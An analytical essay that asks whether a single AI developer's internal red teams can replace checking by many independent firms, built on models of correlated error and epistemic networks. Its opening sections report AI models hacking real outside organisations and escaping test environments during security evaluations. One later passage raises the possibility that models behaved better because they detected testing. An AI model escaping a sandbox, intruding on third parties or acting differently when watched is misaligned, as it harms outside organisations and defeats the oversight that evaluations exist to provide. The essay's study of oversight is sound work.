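# Whether internal red teams and diverse teams can substitute for many independent AI developers

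## What would it mean for internal review to replace other developers?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they check much of their own work before release. Employees attack the models, colleagues review the plans, and managers hire people with different training in the hope that they will notice different things. In the sciences, other groups do much of the checking by trying to reproduce or refute results. Because so few companies can train the most capable models, it matters whether good internal review can replace those other groups. That question is about organisations and probability as much as about AI.

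In July 2026 staff at one of these companies, Anthropic, learned that some of the machines used in their safety tests were connected to the internet, though they had believed none were. The tests measured how well the firm's Claude models could break into computer systems, and the instructions told each model that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between the firm and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it used. In six test runs the models entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents date to April, but neither the firm nor the contractor noticed until late July.

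The victims probably could not have found the fault, since the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had detected nothing. Spot checks of the test records would most likely have missed it too. Anthropic eventually reviewed 141,006 runs, and the six break-ins were about one run in 23,500, so someone who read a thousand records at random would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. It would have been easier for the staff to try to reach the internet from the test machines before the tests began, and Anthropic's list of missed precautions includes a check of this kind. But they had no particular reason to suspect the fault.

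On 21 July Anthropic's competitor OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No such escape happened at Anthropic, but the news prompted its staff to check for incidents of their own. They began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, noted that Anthropic's was the second such disclosure by a major developer in a month. The details come from Anthropic, which was still discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it published them.

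The case can be read as evidence for or against replacing other developers with internal review. The firm and its contractor found the fault within a day or so of starting to look, but they had not looked for about three months, and they started only because another firm had been embarrassed.

### The checkers and the firms

A *frontier developer* is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An *internal red team* is a group of employees assigned to find faults in their own firm's systems, plans or claims. *Organised dissent* is a procedure that makes some members of a group argue against the favoured view. In devil's advocacy, for instance, one person has to make the case against a plan, whether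 or not they believe it. An *outside evaluator*, such as METR or Irregular, is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety claims. Most work at arm's length, though a few have begun to work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put those two models at the top, and *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave each firm's best public model about 174 points. Google is level or nearly so. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The blogger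 thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable and Gemini tied when Fable ran at a lower setting.

Users' votes give a different order. In the weekly Arena ranking that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) published on 23 November, Google held the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six, with no OpenAI model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1488 points against the leader's 1527. On the Elo scale, this 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader in about 56% of direct comparisons. Preference is a rough guide to capability, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judged that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. So four American firms lead, and some Chinese developers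 are close enough behind that a generous definition of the frontier might include them.

### What another developer provides

Another developer may try a different approach. If one firm relies on training its models to refuse dangerous requests and another relies on monitoring what its models do, either method can still work when the other fails. Another developer may also notice an error that the first has missed.

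The third service is that another developer may act on a finding the first firm would ignore. Suppose a red team reports that a model misbehaves when nobody seems to be watching, and management judges the evidence too thin to delay a launch. More detection would not help much, because the firm already has the finding but lacks someone both able and willing to act on it. A rival that reaches the same finding can hold back its own model, publish the result, or sell a product that avoids the problem.

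A developer seldom gets to inspect another firm's unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Frontier Design and METR among the external testers of Fable 5.2 before its release, and mentions no competing developer. A rival usually has to catch errors indirectly. It can try to replicate a published result by running the same test on a released model or on its own, or it can do the same job in a different way and get a conflicting answer.

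The difference between these two routes matters because a rival that copies a test also copies its design choices, and may confirm a result that both firms have got wrong. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic, in advice on building safety tests published in November, warned that results can shift with small design choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. The events of July followed neither route exactly. OpenAI ran its own tests rather than examining Anthropic's, had its own accident and told the public, and people elsewhere learned from it.

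### Three senses of independence

People call a checker independent when it has a different owner, when it makes different mistakes from the people it checks, or when it is free to publish what it finds and turn down work if the terms are bad. A checker can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

AI developers with separate owners can still make the same error. On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a security test. *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控”* (2026), published on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, traces the accident to a configuration error in a test by Irregular, the contractor that Anthropic had used, and quotes Meta's spokesperson as calling the problem identical to Anthropic's. Two competing firms with different staff and models had the same fault because both had bought part of their safety testing from one supplier. A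 shared source of error like this is a *common cause*, and errors that occur together more often than they would if the checkers erred independently are *correlated errors*. The value of adding another checker depends heavily on how correlated its errors are with those of the existing checkers.

Two teams can also tend to miss different faults while working for the same firm. For example, one team might read test records while the other tries to reach the internet from the test machines. If the first team overlooked an open connection because it was tired or rushed, the second could still find it, so the two would seldom miss the same fault. However, neither team could publish its findings without the firm's consent.

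An outside evaluator may be only partly independent of the developer. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release and got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, twenty or more are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio was free to publish its complaint about the lack of time, and did, but it could not set the terms. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that when an assessment depends on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether anyone gets to read it.

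METR is more independent. It takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, and it says it controls its own methods. But NPR also reports that METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' employees and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Through such ties, even a body that has its own budget and speaks for itself could come to share the developers' assumptions, though the ties don't show that METR makes the developers' mistakes.

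AISI, a government body, is further removed from Anthropic, and a disagreement between the two suggests one benefit of that distance. Newer Claude models had behaved better than older ones in tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about the reason. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might have detected that they were being tested. An employee could have raised the same doubt inside the firm, but the public might never have heard of it.

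### The substitution claim and its denial

The substitution claim holds that a frontier developer with a strong red team, a varied staff and serious organised dissent would catch its important errors as reliably as a field of many developers would. Its defenders can grant that no firm has yet reached that standard. Their case rests on access and control. Employees can examine the unreleased model, the training data and the failed experiments, while a rival sees only the finished product and what the firm publishes about it. Management can assign two teams to opposed approaches, while competing companies might all pursue the same one. It can also deliberately hire people who differ from one another and give a reviewer the authority to stop a launch. And if separate firms use the same contractors and methods, each additional firm adds less independence than it would if it used its own.

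People who deny the claim can accept everything it says about access. They object that everyone inside the firm is paid by it, works towards its release date and has absorbed its view of which risks are real. When one of these conditions leads developers into an error, it tends to lead their reviewers into the same one, so another reviewer under the same conditions adds very little. Management also picks the reviewers, frames their question and can overrule their answer. These problems can occur without bad faith: nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone hid the open connection, yet the false belief survived for months.

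Outsiders also cannot easily tell a working internal process from one that exists only on paper. Brundage and colleagues write of companies "checking their own homework", an approach with a mixed record in other industries. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, think developers have many times failed to deploy safeguards on the models they run internally. This is testimony to a journalist, and outsiders would need an audit to settle whether it is correct.

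The disagreement therefore depends on whether a firm can organise itself to remove the common causes of error. Access and control are large advantages if it can, but otherwise better access may only give reviewers more evidence to interpret with the same assumptions.

### Kitcher's division of labour

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) is a classic treatment in the philosophy of science of the case for pursuing several approaches at once. Kitcher asked whether scientists who each reason well can still form a badly run community. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it. If crystallography doesn't work on this molecule, the whole community fails.

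Suppose that there are N chemists and that n of them use the better method. In the simpler version of the model, a method's chance of success climbs quickly with the first few workers and then levels off towards a ceiling. The chance is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) for the better method and p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n))) for the worse. The ceilings p₁ and p₂ measure what each method could achieve with unlimited labour, and k measures how fast it responds to extra hands. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance is then the sum of the two expressions, which is greatest when

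n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some chemists should therefore work on the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. This happens when the workforce is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when the gap between them is modest. Suppose there are twenty chemists, the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.5. The community succeeds with probability 0.60 if everyone works on the better method, and 0.89 if eleven work on the better method and nine on the worse.

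Chemists who care only about the science, and who each choose the best method, will never arrive at that split. Kitcher argues that selfish chemists might. If they want a prize, and everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of it, then crowding a method lowers each chemist's chance of the prize, and some will leave. With the figures above, they settle at fourteen on one method and six on the other, which gives the community a 0.88 chance of success, almost the best available.

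Competing firms are somewhat like these prize-seekers, and rivalry may spread them over approaches that a single research director would never fund. Kitcher also imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all research and could assign eleven chemists to one method and nine to the other. A well-run firm could do the same, which supports the substitution claim as far as variety of approach is concerned. But Kitcher gives the monarch complete control of the workforce and an unerring eye for the merits of theories. If a real director wrongly thinks a method is hopeless, they will assign nobody to it, and then nobody in the firm can show the mistake.

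Kitcher also considers methods that yield little until a critical mass of people work on them. A researcher who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so a large community can stay with one method even when a prize is offered. His solution is a laboratory director who switches methods and brings the whole staff along. Several large firms, each able to redirect hundreds of people at once, look more like that arrangement than many solitary researchers do.

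The model assumes that scientists know each method's odds of success, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, describing his own research project in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, says that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. He prefers to picture research as a landscape where scientists discover the high and low ground only by exploring. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of these models, traces many of the benefits of divided labour to differences among the people who do the work. That finding does not imply that they must work for different employers.

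Kitcher also assumes that any answer a method delivers is recognisably right or wrong, so once one chemist has found the structure, the question is settled. This assumption causes more trouble for safety testing. Anthropic's staff wrongly believed that their test machines were sealed off from the internet, and for months they noticed nothing wrong. When errors are this hard to see, spreading people over several approaches helps only if someone compares the results and the approaches do not all fail together.

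## How much does another checker add when errors are shared?

Suppose several teams each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model breaks a rule, and their firm averages the answers. If their errors are independent, the average keeps getting more accurate as teams join, but if they all use the same faulty test, ten answers are hardly better than one. The *effective number of checkers* is the number of fully independent checkers that would be as informative as the actual ones, whose errors are correlated.

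It takes a few lines to derive. Let each of n checkers make errors with variance s² (the average squared size of an error, if errors in either direction cancel out over time). Let r be the average correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The variance of the n errors added up contains n terms of s², one for each checker, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of checkers. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

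s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of N independent checkers has variance s²/N. Setting the two equal gives

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, ten checkers count as 2.7 independent ones. Adding ninety more would raise that only to 3.26, and no number of checkers could raise it past 1/r, or about 3.33. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 would help far more, raising the count for the original ten to 5.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that judged the same texts and found that they counted as 2.2.

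### A flaw that everyone misses

Averaging is a poor model of fault-finding, because one employee who notices an open internet connection is enough, even if nine colleagues overlook it. The relevant measure is the chance that every team misses the flaw, which depends on whether the common causes of error affect a whole industry or a single firm.

Suppose a flaw exists. With probability a, every team in the industry misses it, perhaps because they all copied the same badly designed test. Otherwise, each firm separately has a probability f that all its teams miss it. The belief at Anthropic that its test machines were offline was roughly this kind of cause. If neither happens, each team still misses the flaw with probability q for reasons of its own, such as tiredness.

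Leave the industry-wide cause aside for a moment. A firm with m teams then misses the flaw with probability f + (1 − f)q^m, because either the firm-wide cause operates or all m teams slip up separately. For k such firms to miss it, this has to happen k times over. Putting the industry-wide cause back in, the chance that everybody misses the flaw is

a + (1 − a)[f + (1 − f)q^m]^k

This is an illustration, and it assumes that every team can examine the flaw. The table uses a = 0.05 and q = 0.3.

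| Who examines the flaw | Share missed if f = 0.2 | Share missed if f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with one team | 47% | 35% |
| One firm with five teams | 24% | 7% |
| One firm with a hundred teams | 24% | 7% |
| Two firms with one team each | 23% | 14% |
| Five firms with one team each | 7% | 5% |

If f is 0.2, a single firm gains almost nothing by adding a sixth team or more, because its miss rate can't fall below a + (1 − a)f, which is 24%. Two small firms with one team each do slightly better than that. Making the teams more careful doesn't help much either. If q falls by half, the firm with five teams still has a miss rate of 24%. If f is 0.02, five internal teams come within two percentage points of five separate firms, and most people would consider that a small loss for the convenience of having everyone in one firm. The dispute over whether internal teams can substitute for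 separate firms is therefore largely about the size of f.

It is also partly about a. If a were 0.3, five separate firms would miss 31% of flaws, and a sixth would catch almost none of these. The model leaves out causes that affect some firms but not others, such as the configuration error that Anthropic and Meta both encountered through their contractor Irregular. Such causes also reduce how much additional firms add.

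The assumption about access favours the separate firms, since a developer can seldom inspect a rival's unreleased model. Suppose four rivals can examine only some of the flaws that arise at a fifth firm, and only that firm's one team can examine the rest. When f is 0.2, the five firms catch more flaws than five internal teams only if the rivals can examine more than about 56% of them. When f is 0.02, the threshold rises to about 94%. Five internal teams can therefore do better even when f is fairly large, provided that rivals can examine few of the flaws.

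Engineers have long had a similar problem with backup equipment. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes the "β-factor", the probability that when one component fails, the others also fail from a common cause. Earlier researchers had claimed some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. If we leave the industry-wide cause out of the two-level model, the corresponding share of a team's misses is f/(f + (1 − f)q). With q = 0.3, β-factors of 0.07 and 0.4 correspond to f of about 0.02 and 0.17. This is only a loose comparison, since reviewers differ from equipment, but it suggests that the values in the table are at least not outlandish. The hardware range covers nearly all the values in dispute, so it gives little reason to prefer one end to the other.

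### Why programmers who never meet fail together

Software offers a closer comparison, because programmers make errors of reasoning. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and acts on the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made code cheap to produce. Its proponents have always hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

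Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails even if the programmers never communicate. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that would fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. Two programs picked at random fail independently on a particular input x, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

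But users don't know which input will come next. Averaged over the inputs, one program fails with a probability equal to the mean of θ, while two fail together with a probability equal to the mean of θ². By the definition of variance,

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least that often, and more often unless every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

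Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs on average, which is 2.5% of all inputs, or ten times as many.

Small departures from independence can greatly increase the number of programs needed when the target failure rate is very low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the user wanted a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen were needed under the pattern of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable. They also showed that voting can increase the failure rate. If 60% of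 programs fail on each hard input and none fail on the others, a majority vote of three programs will fail more often than a single program, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe all this, and the same doubt applies to the effective number of checkers. In the example with a tenth of inputs hard, the correlation between two programs' failures is 0.47, so ten programs count as only 1.9 independent ones. But all ten fail together on only about one input in 10,000, because each program has only a 50% chance of failing on a hard input. If instead every program fails on the same 2.4% of inputs, and each fails at random on 2.6% of the rest, the failure rate of a single program and the correlation between two are unchanged, but all ten fail together on about one input in 40.

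So the effective number is a fair guide when people average their judgements, but it can be badly misleading about whether anyone will catch a flaw. To judge that, we need to know whether there are flaws that nobody in the group can see, which an average correlation doesn't show.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any books but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

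Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program, which earlier researchers had run on several million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on two of those cases.

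About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. In one subtle case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame either mistake on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches individual slips but misses common misconceptions. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been difficult.

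Programs from the two universities, which were 3,000 miles apart, had faults in common. In the two-level model, these errors belonged to a, not f, and an observer who counted institutions would have overestimated how independent the programs were. This casts doubt on the view that a separate owner is enough. But the students had no launch date to meet and no manager who wanted a particular answer, so the experiment could hardly have detected the common causes that critics of internal review say are peculiar to a firm.

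Duplication still improved reliability, despite the shared errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some individual programs. In a million cases, the average single program failed about 700 times and the average group of three about 40 times. Independence would have predicted about one failure for the group, understating its failure rate more than thirtyfold.

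The counts also show how useful one program would be if it were used only to check another. When one program failed, a second chosen at random failed on the same case about 2% of the time. That is about 26 times the average failure rate, so the errors were not independent, but the second program would still have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. One unusually bad program accounted for half of all the failures, which probably makes the overlap look smaller than it otherwise would. Whether 2% is a small overlap depends on how much harm an undetected failure would do.

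### The critics and the reply

The main criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first results appeared. The critics thought that the problem was too small to allow much variety, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that students working without a disciplined method had produced poor programs. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

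The charge of poor quality was the easiest to answer, since the programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. The critics had also used students. In the Virginia and Irvine experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that caused failures coinciding with those of a student with no professional experience. As for size, the specification in the latest Los Angeles study was 64 pages long, compared with six in the Virginia and Irvine experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that it was longer because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

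For AI developers, the most important objection is that a careful organisation can find its shared errors through testing and remove them. Knight and Leveson cited a later study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They thought this made some sense, because the people who write the tests may well misunderstand the same points that programmers commonly misunderstand. That explanation came after the fact, but people who doubt that a firm's reviewers can see past the firm's assumptions have the same mechanism in mind.

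The critics also said that their own studies had got different results. According to the reply, the Los Angeles group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. Two programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated, so a count of identical faults can miss coincident failures. A NASA team that included Kelly, one of the critics, later tested 20 programs from four universities. The programs were developed with a method close to the critics' own, and the team also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

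The reply is convincing on the narrow point that separate development doesn't justify assuming failures are independent. The critics have a stronger case if they mean that the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. Knight and Leveson's students solved one small problem, mostly in geometry, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs.

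### When different methods do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee treated the programmers as random draws from one population, so an input that was hard for one was hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA for method A and θB for method B. The probability that a program from each will fail on the same input is

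(mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's equation, and a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

We can see how demanding this is by returning to the case in which a tenth of inputs each defeat half of the programs, but giving each method its own hard tenth. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together on 1.25% of inputs, five times as often as independence predicts. They match independence when a tenth of A's hard inputs are hard for B, which is the overlap we would expect if the two sets were unrelated. To fail together less often than that, B has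 to do better on A's hard inputs than it does on inputs overall.

Evidence that this happens is thin. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of data. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, a case they call rather contrived. Even when the correlation is positive, two programs developed with different methods will fail together less often than two developed with the same method, as long as the methods are equally reliable and don't make exactly the same inputs hard to handle.

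The result gives some support to the substitution claim, since the mathematics does not require methods A and B to have different owners. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when there are fewer equally good methods than teams, it is best to spread the teams as evenly as possible. A firm with five teams and three such methods should put two teams on each of two methods and one on the third.

However, the theorem applies when one success among the teams is enough, as it would be if any team could stop a launch. Littlewood and colleagues note that where a majority has to agree, a mixture of methods can be less reliable than a single method. A firm that hires reviewers with different approaches and lets them decide by vote may therefore lose some of the benefit of those differences. It may also lose out by choosing an unusual method that is much worse than the usual one, since a weak checker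 that errs in different places may still err in the important places more often than a second copy of the good one.

Managers would also need to know in advance what each method tends to miss, and they seldom do. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the patterns of difficulty for a real project, because estimating them would require many programs written to the same specification. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

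It would be easier to tell whether f is nearer to 0.2 or to 0.02. Suppose a firm has five teams, and take fifty flaws that are visible to someone in the industry. We would expect all five teams to miss about ten of the flaws if f is 0.2, and about one if it is 0.02. A fair sample is hard to get, because it has to include flaws that the firm's own staff have not found. Either someone outside has to discover those flaws, or the firm has to plant flaws and see which ones its teams catch. Staff can only plant the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so this test would tend to underestimate f.

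## Does the number of groups matter more than how closely they are connected?

The calculations so far assume that checkers never see one another's results. Real researchers do, and they use those results to help decide what to test next, so one misleading result can change what many people work on. *Connectivity* is how many members of a research community see one another's results directly. Colleagues in one firm usually see much more of each other's work than of a rival's. If close contact makes people give up good ideas too early, a large firm has a weakness that several separate firms might avoid. But if success depends mainly on how many people are working on a problem, one large firm could do as well as several separate ones.

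### How a community can abandon the better option

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of this kind of learning in 1998, and Zollman applied it to science in 2007 in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In the model, researchers choose between an established treatment, which they know works 50% of the time, and a new one. The new treatment works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts by assigning a random probability to the new treatment being better. In each round, those whose probability is above one half try the new treatment 1,000 times each, and the others use the old one. Everyone then updates by Bayes' theorem on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

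Results with the old treatment give no information about the new one. So if everyone's belief in the new treatment falls below one half, nobody tries it again, and the community stays with the old, worse treatment for good.

The update is simple if we write beliefs as odds. A belief of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and

new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(successes − failures)

Suppose the pooled results show 110 more failures than successes. The researcher's odds that the new treatment is better are multiplied by about 0.64, falling from 1.5 to 0.97, and the researcher's belief falls from 0.6 to about 0.49. The researcher then gives up on the new treatment, even though it is better. If five researchers try the new treatment 1,000 times each, their pooled results will show at least 110 more failures than successes roughly one time in twenty. Everyone who sees those results and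 whose belief was below about 0.61 will then stop testing the treatment.

Zollman gives a smaller example of how sharing results can harm a group. Four researchers start with beliefs of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better, so only the last two test it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher's belief falls to 0.46, so the testing stops. If she had seen only her own result, her belief would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried again. With Zollman's figures, the group loses the better treatment in this way 16% of the time.

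### Fewer links, slower and better answers

Zollman simulated communities of researchers connected in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. A wheel is a cycle with one member who is also connected to all the others. He ran each simulation 10,000 times. At every size he tried, communities connected in a cycle found the better treatment most often, and those in a complete network found it least often. Philosophers call this the *Zollman effect*. But the complete network was by far the fastest, so a community has to give up speed for reliability.

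He also tried every possible network of up to six people and found that the sparser ones were generally more reliable. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network of six as in the most reliable one. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people, and someone else keeps testing the treatment long enough to correct the error.

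The sparse network preserves what Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, calls *transient diversity*, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the rival options before the community settles. It can come from limiting what researchers see or from giving them extreme starting beliefs that take a lot of evidence to shift. If a community has both, the disagreement never ends, and the researchers fail to agree on the better option.

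A firm can get this benefit without cutting its staff off from one another. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits all help groups in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer. A manager could arrange most of that inside one company, for instance by guaranteeing an unpopular project two years of funding.

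### The effect fades when the problem is easier

Zollman thought that the order of the three networks would be the same whatever numbers went into the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor disagreed after rerunning it with a much wider range of numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They kept ten agents and 1,000 trials a round but raised the new option's success rate. At 0.51, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points. From 0.525 upwards, there was none.

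This is because a larger difference between the options takes much less evidence to detect. To have a 97.5% chance of seeing more successes than failures, researchers need about 960,000 trials when the success rate is 0.501, but only about 9,600 when it is 0.51 and 1,500 when it is 0.525. Ten agents who each make 1,000 trials a round can collect 9,600 in one round if they all try the option, so a misleading run of results has little time to spread before better evidence outweighs it.

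Network size has a similar effect. At the original success rate of 0.501, a group of 100 agents in a complete network still found the better option in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. A group of 100 in a cycle found it in 100% of runs but took 1,977 rounds. Few organisations would wait almost a hundred times as long to remove an error rate below 1%.

Smaller batches of data, by contrast, made the Zollman effect stronger. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that cutting links helps only when learning is hard, because there are few researchers, small batches or very similar options. They never saw the effect reverse in this model, so fewer links slowed learning but did not make it less accurate. They thought other remedies were better for hard problems, such as researchers who stubbornly keep testing both options, or a rule about how much data a community needs before it drops one.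 These remedies let everyone see all the evidence.

Some safety questions are hard in this sense. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If a new precaution halved that rate, and Anthropic did that many runs with the precaution and as many without it, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least as many break-ins with the precaution as without. But developers can run far more trials than a hospital can, and they have more than ten researchers, so their problems may not all fall in the narrow range where links do harm.

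Another reason for doubt comes from a variant of the model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the cycle does better than the complete network when agents explore like this 5% of the time, but worse when they do so 35% of the time. Explorers give something up while everybody else benefits, so people left to themselves tend to explore too little. A firm can pay its staff to explore, whereas competing firms may each hope that a rival will do it instead.

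Even a large community can suffer from too many links on a different kind of problem, where the best answer is hard to find. In *Threshold Phenomena in Epistemic Networks*, Grim had 50 agents search a range of possible answers, with the best one hidden in a narrow peak. Each agent saw how well its neighbours' answers did and moved towards the best of them. A ring (the same arrangement as a cycle) found the peak in 66 of 100 runs, and a complete network found it in 32. On two easier problems, every network succeeded in every run.

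In Grim's simulations, having 50 agents did not make up for the harm of a complete network, although having 100 nearly did in the other simulations. This is probably because Grim's agents abandon their own part of the landscape when they copy somebody else, so all 50 can soon be searching in one place. Choosing between two known safety methods is more like the Bala-Goyal model, while trying to imagine an unknown kind of failure is more like Grim's search. If so, close contact within a large firm does less harm when people are choosing between known methods than when they are looking for new kinds of failure.

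### A firm may have only one starting belief

For choices between known options, these results favour the claim that internal red teams and diverse teams can substitute for many independent developers. A firm whose staff can see all of one another's results resembles a large complete network, and such networks do very well. Dividing the firm into several companies would barely improve the accuracy of its choices and would make them much slower.

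However, the model draws each researcher's starting belief separately. Each belief has an even chance of falling below one half, so the chance that all ten researchers in a group start below it is 1 in 1,024. A big community therefore almost always contains someone who will try the new option. But if everyone in a firm starts with the same belief, perhaps because they learned the field from the same people or because new staff soon pick up the house view, the firm has only one draw, however many people it employs. Half the time, nobody in it ever tests the option. With k such firms, each with its own draw, the probability that nobody tests it is (1/2)^k, which is 25% for two firms, about 6% for four and about 0.1% for ten.

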